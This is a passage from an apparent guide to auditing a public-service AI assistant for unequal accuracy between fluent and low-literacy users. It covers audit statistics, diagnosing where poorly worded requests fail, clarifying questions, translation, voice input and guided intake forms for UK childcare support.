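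Unlike McNemar's test, this calculation includes the 15 case files that the assistant got wrong in both wordings. If the assistant declined to answer the fluent writer but wrongly told the other writer that they qualified for a payment, McNemar's test would treat the two results as equal.

### Mistakes that create or hide a gap

Leaving out unanswered requests can hide much of a gap. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses because software couldn't classify them as yes or no. In an audit, the exclusions may be concentrated in one group. Suppose 2 of the 19 failures with fluent requests were refusals, compared with 12 of the 35 failures with low-literacy ones. An auditor who counted only answered requests would report success rates of 85.6% for fluent requests and 78.7% for low-literacy ones, a gap of 6.9 points instead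 of 13.3.

Testing one group with more wordings than the other can create a gap. *PSF-Med* counts a flip if any of several paraphrases changes the answer, so its flip rate tends to rise with the number of paraphrases. If each of five rewordings had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail 23% of the time. Comparing one fluent wording with the worst of five clumsy ones would produce a gap even if all six were equally likely to fail.

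Hua and colleagues' work on test formats suggests that rigid marking can have the same effect. For example, an assistant might answer a simply worded request by describing "a government top-up for nursery fees". Software that searches for the words "Tax-Free Childcare" would mark that reply wrong, although a person with low literacy might find it easier to understand.

Counting repeated runs as separate case files makes a result look more certain than it is. The worked audit sent each wording of its 120 case files five times, and treating those runs as 600 independent cases would give a margin of error of about 3.4 points instead of 7.6.

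The opposite mistake is to treat a small audit that finds no significant difference as evidence of equal treatment. With 30 case files instead of 120 and the same proportions, the assistant would answer five correctly only in the fluent wording and one only in the low-literacy wording. The gap would still be 13.3 points, but the exact p-value would be 0.22, so a supplier could truthfully report no significant difference.

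## Finding the stage at which a poorly worded request fails

In the worked audit, the assistant gave the right answer to 101 of 120 fluent requests but only 85 of the low-literacy ones. The 16-case difference could be due to missing facts, a filter that rejects requests, or a search that finds the wrong pages. A department that fixes the wrong fault will spend money without narrowing the gap.

To find the cause, the auditor repairs only one stage and runs the audit again. If the score rises, that stage was part of the problem. This requires a test copy of the assistant in which the auditor can see and replace what each stage produces, such as the passages the search found. A buyer should write this access into the contract, because without it the auditor can change only the request.

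The auditor should rerun all 120 requests, not just the failures. Answers vary from run to run, so some failed requests will succeed by chance the second time, and an auditor who reran only the failures would wrongly attribute those successes to the repair. Liu and colleagues reran only the failures in CIVI, their test of questions about public services, so some of the corrections they report may be due to chance.

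Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between models, though. The share of failures in which the model never found the right page ranged from 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a search on only 13.5% of questions. An auditor therefore can't assume that two assistants fail at the same stage.

### Facts missing from the request

Elena's shortest request ("daughter 2 year. me and husband work. goverment pay nursery?") leaves out the couple's earnings, and a search can't find them. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) made questions vaguer, for example by changing "rapper" to "artist". Models did worse on the vaguer questions even when given only the correct documents.

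Restoring the missing facts to each request, in the writer's own style, tests this stage. In the worked audit, this raises the score from 85 to 94.

The added words may also help the search. "No universal credit", for example, contains an official term that could bring up the right childcare page. To separate the two effects, the auditor can run the search on the original request and show the added facts only to the model that writes the answer. If the score then reached 91 instead of 94, better searching would account for the other three cases.

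### Checks that turn a request away

Before an assistant searches, it may check whether a request is safe and within its scope. A model that sorts requests by type might mistake "goverment pay nursery?" for a question about public spending and decline to answer. Simple filters can also block people, as GOV.UK Chat's rejects any request that contains a phone number, and someone who struggles to summarise an official letter may paste in the whole text, including the office's number.

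There is little direct evidence on how often clumsy wording triggers these checks. For instance, Branco and colleagues did not report their Portuguese system's mistaken refusals separately for each wording.

The closest experiment concerns assistants that decide whether a question requires a search. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had 12 people reword 600 quiz questions, producing two new versions of each. The new wordings changed one model's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases, depending on the set of questions. Misspellings led models to skip a needed search in up to 9.4% of cases. Deciding whether a request is allowed is a different task, but it can also depend on how a model interprets a few words.

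To isolate this stage, the auditor manually labels every valid request as in scope and switches off the filters in the test copy. This puts nobody's privacy at risk because the requests are invented. Any rise in the score comes from requests that the checks had rejected. Some assistants also check the draft answer, and the auditor should bypass that check separately.

### Searches that miss the right page

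A *keyword search* looks for pages that contain the words in the request. If Elena writes "nursery" and the official page uses only "childcare", the search may miss it. A *meaning-based search*, like GOV.UK Chat's, represents the meaning of the request and of each passage as lists of numbers, then compares the lists. It can connect "nursery" with "childcare", but a spelling mistake can change the list for the whole request.

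Perçin and colleagues found that keyword searches handled typing errors better, while meaning-based searches handled unnecessary detail better. This is probably because a keyword search can still match the correctly spelt words in a request, but is more likely to match the wrong page when the request contains extra words.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, report that how much a typo affects meaning-based search depends on which word it is in. In Elena's request, misspelling "nursery" would probably do more harm than writing "goverment".

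The losses at the search stage can be large. *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) tested two meaning-based search programs on four sets of questions and measured how well the top five passages covered the answer. Typing errors lowered the score by an average of 18.5% of its original value. Using software to translate the questions into Afrikaans and back lowered it by 19.6%, but having a model make them more polite lowered it by only 6.5%.

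The largest fall, about 40%, came from informal rewrites of a set of questions based on real web searches. These rewrites were long and chatty, such as "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Cao and colleagues argue that length is not the cause, because the translated questions also did badly, despite being slightly shorter than the originals. But padding could still be why the chatty questions failed. A person who types three blunt words might have less trouble with the search, or a different kind of trouble.

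Of these tests, translating a request into another language and back comes closest to reproducing a second-language request, but it can also misspell names. In one published example, the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey", and the people who checked the questions accepted changes of up to two letters in a name. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from misspelled names rather than foreign phrasing.

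Dialect also affects searches. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) used software to add features of African American Language (also called African American English) to 4,999 medical questions in mainstream American English. Six search programs then looked for the doctor's original reply to each question among 112,165 replies. All six ranked that reply lower, on average, for the African American Language versions.

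Some of those versions are unconvincing, such as "how might can that renal functions be monitored". But the researchers also found a difference in the same direction among real questions that a program had classified by dialect. Those questions could differ in subject as well as language, so the two comparisons are stronger evidence together than separately.

Searching can make an assistant more sensitive to wording overall. On one set of factual questions, Cao and colleagues found that rewording reduced accuracy by an average of 22.5% for systems that searched and 10.8% for the same models without search. A government assistant still needs to search, because rules change, but its operator shouldn't assume that official pages will make up for clumsy wording.

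Repeated searching does not always correct a bad start either. In one of Jang and colleagues' examples, a question asks which of two films had the older director. After a person reworded it, the model's first two searches were almost the same as for the original. By the fourth, it was searching for a "korean movie director" and missed the evidence it needed. Spelling mistakes reduced a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% on a set of questions that required several facts. However, the mistakes were severe, including "ght childer ar the directer".

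An auditor can check whether the right passage is missing from the results or only too far down the list. Cao and colleagues found that one program's loss from typing errors was 22.2% when they counted the top five passages, but 12.0% when they counted the top 100. Software that re-sorted the results also helped reworded questions more than the originals.

In another common technique, a model drafts a hypothetical answer and the assistant searches with that draft. This slightly improved results for most of the rewordings, but made results 11% worse for questions translated into Afrikaans and back. A fix that helps people who misspell words could therefore harm people writing in a second language.

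To isolate the effect of the search, the auditor keeps the rough request but gives the writing model the passages that the search found for the fluent version. In the worked audit, doing this after adding the missing facts raises the score from 94 to 99. Supplying the correct official page instead would also fix searches that fail for fluent writers, so it would measure the overall harm from bad searches rather than their contribution to the gap.

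### Requests that the model misreads

A model with all the facts and the right passages can still misinterpret the request. It might read "nursery pay daughter 2 year" as a request for two years of help, when Elena means that her daughter is two.

Perçin and colleagues found that models mostly recovered from typing errors once they had the correct documents, especially when only a tenth of the words were misspelled. This suggests that misspellings do more harm when the system searches for documents than when it writes the answer. But the models could answer those questions by copying facts from a document. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on problems that required reasoning, and working out whether Elena earns enough is more like those problems.

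Liu and Chu measured how much different edits to a request changed models' internal representations of it. Typing errors in one to three words changed them more than stray spaces, capitals or punctuation did, and replacing words with synonyms changed them least. Rearranging the words in the instructions around a question also had more effect than using synonyms. The models were small, but the results fit the view that misspelled words cause more trouble than simple vocabulary.

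To test for misreading, the auditor corrects only the spelling and grammar in the copy of the request that the writing model receives. The facts, vocabulary and retrieved passages stay the same. The search must still use the original request, because the corrected copy could retrieve better passages, and the auditor could mistake the effect of those passages for better reading.

### Replies as thin as the request

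A model may interpret a brief or vague request correctly but still give a brief or vague reply. Zhou and colleagues found that requests with poorly developed content tended to get replies that were also poorly developed. Elena, for example, might get one sentence about the 30 free hours and nothing about Tax-Free Childcare, when a fuller request would have got an explanation of both schemes.

In their writing tasks, the content of the request affected reply quality less for personal messages and for edits to text the user supplied. Content may also matter less when retrieved passages provide material that the request lacks.

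Scoring replies for both correctness and completeness helps to distinguish thin replies from misreadings. A misreading usually leads to a statement that is wrong for this person, while a thin reply may be accurate but incomplete. To isolate thin replies, the auditor keeps the request and passages the same and tells the writing model to cover every scheme in the passages that might apply, with its conditions. The fluent requests need the same instruction, because it may improve those replies too. If the scores for fluent and poorly worded requests both rise by four cases, the service has improved but the gap is unchanged.

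### Answers that people can't read or follow up

None of these repairs shows whether a person can use the answer. Some people reading the 85 answers marked right would still miss the scheme they need, just as many of Bean and colleagues' participants missed the right diagnosis.

At this stage, the auditor needs real participants, randomly assigned to three groups. One group reads the assistant's original reply, another reads a version with the same content in short sentences and common words, and the third hears a helper read the original aloud. Everyone then says what they would do next.

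If the plain version helps people with low literacy more than it helps fluent readers, difficult writing contributes to the gap. If listening helps but the plain version doesn't, the main obstacle is probably reading itself, and simpler sentences won't be enough.

Asking follow-up questions needs a separate test. After the assistant's first reply, the helper tells half the participants that they can ask another question and offers to type it. The helper mustn't suggest what to ask. If more people in this half end up with the right next step, the other half probably didn't know they could continue or found typing too hard.

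### Dividing up the 16 cases

The table shows the results of the two repairs in the worked audit.

| What the auditor tested | Right answers out of 120 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Low-literacy requests as written | 85 | |
| The same requests with the missing facts added | 94 | 9 |
| Missing facts added and the fluent version's passages supplied | 99 | 5 |
| Fluent requests | 101 | 2 |

Of the 13.3-point gap, the missing facts account for 7.5 points, the passages for 4.2, and something else for the remaining 1.7. Supplying passages by hand also bypasses the scope check, so the five cases may include some that the check had rejected. The auditor can find out by bypassing the check but leaving the search unchanged. If that raised the score from 94 to 95, the check would have caused one of the five failures.

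The last two cases could be due to misreading, thin replies or chance. The second fluent wording scored 100, so equally well-written requests can differ by one or two cases. These figures are also net changes, so a repair that adds nine right answers might have corrected 11 and spoiled two. The auditor should read all 13.

Even the five-case increase is uncertain. If the passages corrected five answers and spoiled none, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the missing facts corrected nine and spoiled none, the p-value would be 0.004. An audit large enough to detect a gap may be too small to measure precisely how much each stage contributes to it.

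The shares also depend on the order of the repairs. Suppose the auditor supplies the passages first and the score rises from 85 to 88. Adding the facts then brings it to 99. The two repairs still gain 14 cases together, but the passages now account for three and the facts for 11.

This happens because some requests need both repairs. The right passage about childcare and Elena's earnings are each of little use to the assistant without the other, so whichever repair comes second gets the credit. When either repair would be enough on its own, the first one can get the credit instead.

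The auditor should therefore report a range, here 9 to 11 cases for the missing facts and 3 to 5 for the passages. The facts matter more in either order, so the department should start with ways to collect them, such as clarifying questions or guided forms. Testing every order becomes laborious as repairs are added, since four repairs have 24 possible orders. As a shortcut, the auditor can test each repair on its own and again after all the others.

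### Does the assistant react to who seems to be writing?

A model might also infer from rough English that the writer has little education, and so give a simpler or less helpful answer. Correcting the spelling can't show whether this happened, because it changes both the text and the impression of the writer, and either change could improve the answer.

Tang and colleagues show that such an inference is possible. Simple programs could identify a question's dialect from the list of numbers that a search program had produced for it, more reliably than from its individual words alone. But this doesn't prove that an assistant treats the writer differently because of that information. Because the researchers changed the text of the questions, their results can't distinguish a reaction to the writer's identity from difficulty with the wording.

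The auditor can separate them by keeping the text of the request fixed and changing only the stated identity, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did with their biographies. The auditor sends Elena's request once after "I left school at 14" and once after "I have a degree in chemistry". Neither fact affects her right to childcare support, so the answers should be equally good. A third version begins with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "I have lived on this street for years", to check whether adding any sentence changes the answer.

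If the answers differ consistently, the assistant reacts to stated education. To test whether it guesses education from the wording, the auditor can compare the same three openings on the rough version of the request. If the answer is poor with the irrelevant sentence but good with the chemistry degree, the assistant had probably been assuming that the writer was less educated, because the rough text is identical in both. If all three answers are equally poor, the auditor has no sign of such a guess and should go back to the ordinary causes, such as the search or the missing facts.

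## Helping people say what they need in conversation

Missing facts and poor searches caused most of the gap in the worked audit. A department can tackle both and still let people write freely. The assistant can ask for missing facts, restate a request in official terms before it searches, accept speech and other languages, and give answers that more people can act on.

### Choosing a clarifying question

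A clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply could change the advice. Suppose 100 families send Elena's shortest request, and the assistant has to say whether each one qualifies for Tax-Free Childcare. Leaving immigration status aside, 60 qualify, 25 don't because they get Universal Credit, and 15 don't because a parent earns too little or too much. For simplicity, assume the 25 on Universal Credit would all pass the earnings test.

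| What the assistant asks before it answers | Right answers per 100 families |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it tells everyone they qualify) | 60 |
| Which nursery will your daughter go to? | 60 |
| What do you each earn? | 75 |
| Do you get Universal Credit? | 85 |
| Universal Credit, then earnings | 100 |

The assistant should ask about Universal Credit first, because doing so corrects the most answers. Asking about the nursery is friendly but useless, since no reply would change the advice.

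Researchers have tried to automate the choice of whether to ask a clarifying question and which one to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model takes a list of possible meanings of a request, each with a probability, and estimates how good an immediate answer would be across all of them. A question is worth asking only if it would improve on that estimate. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that has several models answer the request, simulates a user's reply to each possible question, and has the models answer again. The method then picks the question that most reduces the disagreement between their answers.

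Relying on disagreement between models to decide what to ask is risky for a public service. If every model assumes that Elena earns an ordinary wage, they will agree from the start and the method will produce no questions. The conditions in the official rules are a safer source of questions.

In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) tested a method based on the rules for 82 benefits in New York. GPT-4o, now an old model, questioned simulated households and judged which benefits they could get. The score, from 0 to 100, penalises both missed entitlements and wrongly promised ones. GPT-4o scored 35.7 when it chose its own questions, about the same as random guessing, and 55.6 when a program written from the rules determined which fact it needed next. It asked about 16 questions per conversation either way.

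Without the program, models often stopped before they had all the facts, or asked about the user but not the rest of the household. They also asked whether income was below a particular limit, when asking for the amount would have helped with several benefits at once. But the program couldn't recover if someone replied "I don't know", which was a serious weakness.

People who struggle with official terms may well give that reply. Elena doesn't know what she will earn over three months, but she knows her hours and hourly pay. Each question therefore needs an easier version to fall back on.

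### How many questions before people leave

One model in Toles and colleagues' experiment asked an average of 62 questions per conversation. Real people, unlike the simulated users in the experiment, can leave before answering that many. More questions may not help much either. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software engineering, reports that success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share that could be answered fell.

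Each extra turn also adds to the wait. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and the Government Digital Service found that satisfaction rose when it simulated faster answers.

The right number of questions depends on how many people give up at each one, which may differ between groups. The next table continues the example with invented figures for two groups of 100 families. At each question, 5% of the remaining families give up in one group and 20% in the other.

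| Questions asked | Families with a right answer if 5% leave each time | Families with a right answer if 20% leave each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Universal Credit | 81 | 68 |
| Universal Credit and earnings | 90 | 64 |

The question about earnings helps the patient group and harms the other, and the gap between them doubles from 13 points to 26. If the groups are the same size, the overall success rate still rises from about 74% to 77%, so a department that looked only at that figure would add the question.

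The assistant can reduce this harm by giving a partial answer with each question it asks, such as "You may be able to get help with nursery fees. Do you get Universal Credit?" Someone who leaves without replying at least knows that help exists.

### People check less after they have been asked

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as buying a smart lock or choosing a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by offering installation in two weeks when the limit was one.

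People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%) and spent less time reading (an average of 55 seconds against 81). Participants accepted 60% of answers with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere.

If an assistant asks what Elena earns and then applies the wrong limit, she may be especially likely to believe the answer. Showing her earnings beside the limit would give her a chance to notice the mistake, as in "You earn £260 a week. The minimum is about £203."

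The experiment doesn't show whether clarifying questions make answers more accurate, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. It also doesn't show how people with low literacy or limited English would react, because every participant spoke English as a first language and had completed at least 200 earlier online studies.

### Restating a request in official terms

To improve a search, an assistant can have a language model rewrite the request first. "Goverment pay nursery?" might become "childcare support for working parents of a two-year-old", which is much closer to the wording of the official guidance. The Government Digital Service's public record of GOV.UK Chat, published in October 2025, describes a search based on the user's own question and mentions no rewriting step.

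Rewriting a request can add an assumption that the person never made. Official childcare pages use "working parents" for people who meet an earnings condition. The mother who works eight hours a week could send the same request as Elena, and the rewritten version would call her a working parent, which she isn't under that definition. The search would find the right page, but the answer could wrongly assume that she meets the earnings condition.

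Reading the restatement back helps only if it is in plain words. The mother would truthfully answer yes to "Are you both working parents?", but the assistant still wouldn't know what each parent earns. A better version separates what she said from what the assistant still needs: "You want help paying for nursery. Your daughter is two. You both work. I don't know yet what you each earn. Is that right?" The assistant should also keep the original request and search with both versions, so that a bad restatement can't replace what the person wrote.

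This adds a step for the software and another message for the citizen to read. To limit the reading, the assistant could ask for confirmation only when a mistake would change the advice. The medical experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that the extra step can help. Rewriting patients' accounts as clinical summaries roughly halved the gap in accuracy, although the model sometimes invented details.

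Rewriting can also help a human reader. Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, took 20 real messages from a Chinese website where people write to local leaders. GPT-4o made each message clearer, shorter and more polite. Then 214 civil servants rated a mix of originals and rewrites on five-point scales.

The rewrites scored 0.52 points higher for politeness, but only 0.15 higher for clarity and 0.13 higher for ease of reply. Politeness doesn't help a search program, so the small gain in clarity is the more relevant result. The civil servants didn't act on the messages, so the study can't show whether anyone would have received better help.

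The model had instructions to soften emotional language, which might hide how serious a problem is. Average urgency ratings fell by 0.07 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and Zhang and Nie conclude that such worries may be overstated. However, their margin of error includes a fall of 0.17. The civil servants also rated the rewritten complaints as needing less empathy (3.24 instead of 3.50). A public service should restate the facts of a request without removing the person's expressions of distress.

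### Using one's own language

Most people with limited English can state their needs well in another language. An assistant can answer directly in that language, or translate the request into English, search, and translate the answer back. Either way, the person relying on the answer may be unable to spot a mistake.

The government told Which? that GOV.UK Chat launched without translation because errors would damage the tool's reliability. People who translate the answers themselves still face the risk of errors. Croydon, a London council with its own AI assistant, uses its page *Translating our pages* to direct readers to their browsers' translation tools, which cover more than 100 languages. Readers then have to check the translation themselves, which is hard if they can't read the English original well.

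The chatbot also answers only in English. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, Josephine McCartney, who runs the charity The Childhood Trust, says an English-only service fails to reach people who speak English as a second language, who often need extra help with benefits.

Some official pages already exist in other languages. According to *Consider translations*, the guidance for government publishers, departments decide whether to translate a page unless a policy requires it, and the available languages include Albanian, Arabic and Bangla. An assistant could link to these translations even if it can't yet write answers in those languages.

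Welsh Government's *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that Microsoft Teams can now transcribe Welsh and English at the same time, and that researchers at Bangor University have built models that translate and reply in Welsh. Officials evidently still want better results. Peters (2026), in *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again*, reports that the Welsh Government is giving data and expertise to the AI company Cosine, two years after a similar deal with OpenAI.

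A department could release one language at a time, starting with those in which its assistant passes the same case files as in English. The main cost would be paying people who can mark answers in each language. A model judge is a poor substitute because it can give the same content different marks in different languages.

### How much imperfect English an assistant can handle

People don't always need translation. *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (Teng, 2026) describes interviews with seven migrant women who care for older people in Singapore and who each tried an emotional support chatbot. Four said they could communicate effectively in English despite their limited command of it, and some were surprised that the chatbot understood short, broken messages. One said, "we're just talking a little bit, but it can reply a long long thing".

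Three of the women at first found it hard to write detailed requests in English and were more comfortable in their own languages. The replies also contained English words that one participant didn't understand.

The study is valuable because the researchers recruited participants in person, in public places, and so reached people whom online research platforms tend to miss. But it is much easier to make someone feel understood than to give them a correct answer about benefits. A sympathetic reply can suit someone even if the chatbot has guessed their exact circumstances wrongly. The study did not measure accuracy, and the chatbot declined to give legal or financial advice.

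### Speaking instead of typing

Voice input can help people who speak a language well but struggle to write it, including native speakers with low literacy. It avoids their spelling mistakes, which did more harm than broken grammar in several of the experiments described earlier. Speech can include hesitations such as "um", but these barely affected the models Zhu and colleagues tested.

Voice input usually fails by mishearing a word. If the software turns "thirteen pounds" into "thirty pounds", the request still reads fluently, so nothing looks wrong. The assistant should repeat back any amounts, dates and uses of "not" before it relies on them, aloud if the person prefers. A department should also test voice input with the accents of its own users, because a system that mishears some groups more often would put them at a new disadvantage.

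Governments are interested in voice AI, but it is hard to tell from announcements how well it works. In *UK signs AI deal with ElevenLabs for public service voice AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the British government signed an agreement with the voice software company. It was the fifth agreement of its kind, and according to Stan, the earlier one with OpenAI had produced nothing.

### Plain answers with one next step

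Better input doesn't help if the person can't use the answer. In the simulated conversation described earlier, Elena's persona received a 180-word answer and missed one of two schemes. The same advice could take 37 words: "You can probably get help with nursery fees. There are two schemes: 30 free hours a week for 38 weeks a year, and Tax-Free Childcare. It depends on your immigration status. Next step: open the childcare calculator."

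This version puts the conclusion first, names both schemes and gives the user one action to take. GOV.UK Chat already directs people to the childcare calculator and a benefits eligibility checker, according to the government's announcement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*. People told the Government Digital Service in user research that they valued a clear starting point that didn't overwhelm them.

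Short answers also help with some accessibility problems. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* describes a fault on Android phones, where the screen doesn't automatically follow the text being read or highlighted in a very long reply.

Plain answers most often go wrong by leaving out a condition that matters. If the short answer above omitted immigration status, it would be easier to read but wrong for some families. Editors should cut background and repetition first, and keep every condition that could reverse the advice.

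Zhang and Nie also asked 220 citizens to rate officials' replies, some of which GPT-4o had rewritten to be simpler, warmer and more polite. Ratings for clarity rose by only 0.10 points out of five, while politeness rose by 0.34 and trust in government by 0.27. If a rewrite increases trust more than understanding, people may rely more on advice they have misread.

About 88% of those citizens had a university degree, so they may have found the original replies easy enough. The analysis adjusts for education but doesn't show whether less educated people gained more from the rewrites. Participants also rated how clear the replies seemed but didn't have to show that they understood them. It would be a stronger test to ask people with low literacy what they would do next, as in the reading test for diagnosing a gap.

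### Telling people how to ask

The cheapest remedy is to give users advice on wording. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*, from a tax publisher, warns that an answer may not fit users' circumstances if they leave out key information. It also tells people to read the whole reply in case it contains conditions.

This advice is sound, but the people who need it most will find it hardest to follow. Elena can't supply the key facts if she doesn't know which ones they are, and someone who reads slowly can't easily search a long reply for exceptions. Fluent users are also more likely to read the tips. Relying on such advice leaves the people who struggle most to work out which facts matter, even though the service's rules already specify them.

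Some tips do reduce the burden. An assistant can tell people that spelling doesn't matter, if that's true, and that they can reply if they don't understand. The official guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains that users can ask follow-up questions, but gives no advice on wording. It also suggests clearing old messages before asking about something new, to make answers more accurate. People who do this may have to state their earnings again, and the assistant should warn them.

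Example questions may work better than instructions, if they don't require official vocabulary. The government's announcement includes "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?", which is useful only to someone who has heard of Pension Credit. Another example begins "I'm coming up to retirement" and asks what benefits might be available, which shows people they can start from their situation.

In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), the Government Digital Service says its next priority is helping people ask their first question, especially those with little or no experience of AI. The app's three introductory screens cover what the assistant does, the risk of mistakes and the use of personal data.

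Training in person can go further because it can address distrust as well as wording. Nova New Opportunities, a charity in London, runs workshops where staff explain to people how the NHS app works. Its chief executive, Lizzie Cho, told Big Issue that GOV.UK Chat would probably be very helpful to people with higher literacy who already trust official systems, but might exclude those in most need. This is a prediction based on her work with local people. Workshops take staff time and reach few people, so they can't make up for a service that is hard to use.

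A department should test tips on each group separately, like any other remedy. If tips raised the success rates in the worked audit from 84% to 90% for fluent requests and from 71% to 72% for low-literacy ones, both groups would do better, but the gap would grow from 13 points to 18.

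## Using guided intake forms

In the worked audit, low-literacy requests trailed fluent ones by 16 cases, and missing facts accounted for 9 to 11 of those. *Guided intake* addresses this problem directly by using a fixed, branching series of simple questions to collect the facts an answer depends on. The service decides which facts matter, so Elena only has to report what she earns and doesn't need to know that childcare support depends on it.

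An assistant that makes up its own questions can miss the important ones. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) tested a tool for the Oregon State Bar that matches people with the right kind of lawyer, using follow-up questions written by language models. They invented 200 cases, each with one hidden fact that could change the match. The tool's questions brought out the fact in 69% of cases overall, but in only 10% of those involving domestic violence. For example, someone who asks for help with a separation may not mention that her partner has cut off her access to money. Family law protocols recommend asking everyone about abuse, and Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding fixed screening questions for such cases.

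### Turning rules into questions

The designer starts by listing the facts that the rules depend on, as an auditor does for a case file. The list is often short. The 82 New York benefits that Toles and colleagues studied depended on fewer than five facts each on average, though one needed 18. Age mattered for 53 of them, so a form covering several benefits can ask for it once and reuse the answer.

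Each fact then becomes one plain question. *Court Form Accessibility*, by Salyzyn, Burkell and colleagues, grades questions by what a person has to do to answer them. Finding a fact, such as a landlord's address, is easier than writing an explanation, such as how a tenant worked out a rent reduction. The form should therefore ask Elena for her hourly pay and weekly hours, and calculate her three-month earnings from them.

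Questions that can make others unnecessary should come early. If Elena says she has no partner, the form can skip the questions about a partner's job and pay. Asking about immigration status at the start would save time for people who don't qualify, but it might frighten off people who do, so that question probably belongs near the end.

Every question needs an "I don't know" button. If an easier version of the question doesn't help the user answer, the form can leave the fact blank and carry on. At the end, software works out the result for each possible answer. Elena might not know whether her husband's £30,000 is before or after tax, but the family qualifies either way. When the result does depend on the missing fact, the form should tell her so and name a document that contains it, such as a payslip.

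Before giving a result, the form shows users their answers in plain words, with a button to change each one. It then passes the answers on as a structured record, with a labelled field for each fact. A language model can write an answer from the record, or a rule-based calculator can work out the result. The record can also help a human adviser. Stanford Law School describes a proposed housing chatbot that would interview applicants, apply a legal aid office's criteria and write a summary for staff.

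### A childcare form for Elena

The government's childcare calculator starts at *Check what help you could get with childcare costs*. Its *What you'll need* page lists what parents should have ready: both partners' hours and income, their children's dates of birth and their likely childcare costs.

The example form in the next table uses the current rules in *Tax-Free Childcare*, *Free Childcare for Working Parents*, *Universal Credit and childcare costs* and *15 hours free childcare (Early Learning for 2 year olds)*. It leaves out some rare cases, such as parents who live abroad but work in the UK.

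| Question | How the answer changes the form |
|---|---|
| 1. Which part of the UK do you live in? | Outside England, it drops the free hours. |
| 2. When was your child born? | It keeps only the schemes for that age. |
| 3. Does your child usually live with you? | If not, it rules out both of Elena's schemes. |
| 4. Are you the child's foster parent? | If so, it drops Tax-Free Childcare and sends the parent to a social worker and the council about free hours. |
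| 5. Do you or your partner get Universal Credit, childcare vouchers, or a childcare bursary or grant? | Any of these rules out Tax-Free Childcare. Universal Credit adds a question about household income. |
| 6. Do you have a partner? | If not, it skips questions 9 and 10. |
| 7. Are you employed, self-employed, on leave or not working? | If the person has been self-employed for under a year, it skips the earnings test. If they aren't working, it asks about benefits such as Carer's Allowance. |
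| 8. What are you paid, and for how many hours? | It asks for the person's age only if the age could change the result. |
| 9 and 10. The same two questions about your partner | The same branches apply. |
| 11. Will either of you have an income above £100,000 this tax year? | If so, it rules out both schemes. |
| 12. Do you both have National Insurance numbers? | If not, it explains that both partners need one. |
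| 13. Are you a British or Irish citizen, do you have or have you applied for settled or pre-settled status, or can you claim public funds? | If not, it asks whether the partner could apply instead, and checks a separate 15-hour scheme for two-year-olds. |

Elena answers 13 questions and never has to give her age. The minimum is £2,643.68 for people aged 21 or over, £2,256.80 for those aged 18 to 20, and £1,664 for apprentices and people under 18. Elena's £3,380 is above all three. The mother who works eight hours a week expects £1,352, which is below them all. The form therefore needs to ask for age only when someone's earnings fall between the lowest and highest minimums.

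The form should check the exceptions before turning that mother down. She might have a second job, or irregular pay that averages higher over the tax year. If her daughter gets Disability Living Allowance, the family can get 15 free hours a week under the scheme for two-year-olds. If no exception applies, the form can still direct her to the 15 hours available for three- and four-year-olds in England.

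The Universal Credit branch needs particular care. A single mother on Elena's wage who gets Universal Credit can't also get Tax-Free Childcare. But her earnings of £13,520 a year are below the £15,400 limit for the two-year-olds' scheme and meet the earnings test for the working parents' scheme. She can get 15 hours from each if she applies for the two-year-olds' scheme first, and she keeps that scheme's 15 hours even if she later stops qualifying as a working parent. Universal Credit may also refund up to 85% of the childcare costs she pays, to a maximum of £1,071.09 a month for one child.

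Elena's own answers produce this record:

| Fact | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | England | Elena |
| Child's date of birth | 14 March 2024 | Elena |
| Child lives with her / is a foster child | Yes / no | Elena |
| Universal Credit, vouchers, bursary or grant | None | Elena |
| Her work and pay | Employed, £13 an hour, 20 hours a week | Elena |
| Her earnings over three months | £3,380 | Calculated |
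| Husband's work and pay | Employed, £30,000 a year | Elena |
| His earnings over three months | £7,500 | Calculated |
| Either income above £100,000 | No | Elena |
| National Insurance numbers | Both | Elena |
| Elena's immigration status | Settled | Elena |
| Result | Tax-Free Childcare: yes. Free hours: 30 a week for 38 weeks a year | Rules |

The record should also include the date on which someone last checked the rules against the official pages.

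### Letting explicit rules decide the outcome

A language model may have the right facts and still choose the wrong category. In Steenhuis and Harvey's experiment, the tool obtained the hidden fact in 138 cases but chose the expected category in only 90 of them. Four people said in their replies that a state agency had scheduled a hearing, which meant they needed a different kind of lawyer, but the tool kept all four in the general employment category.

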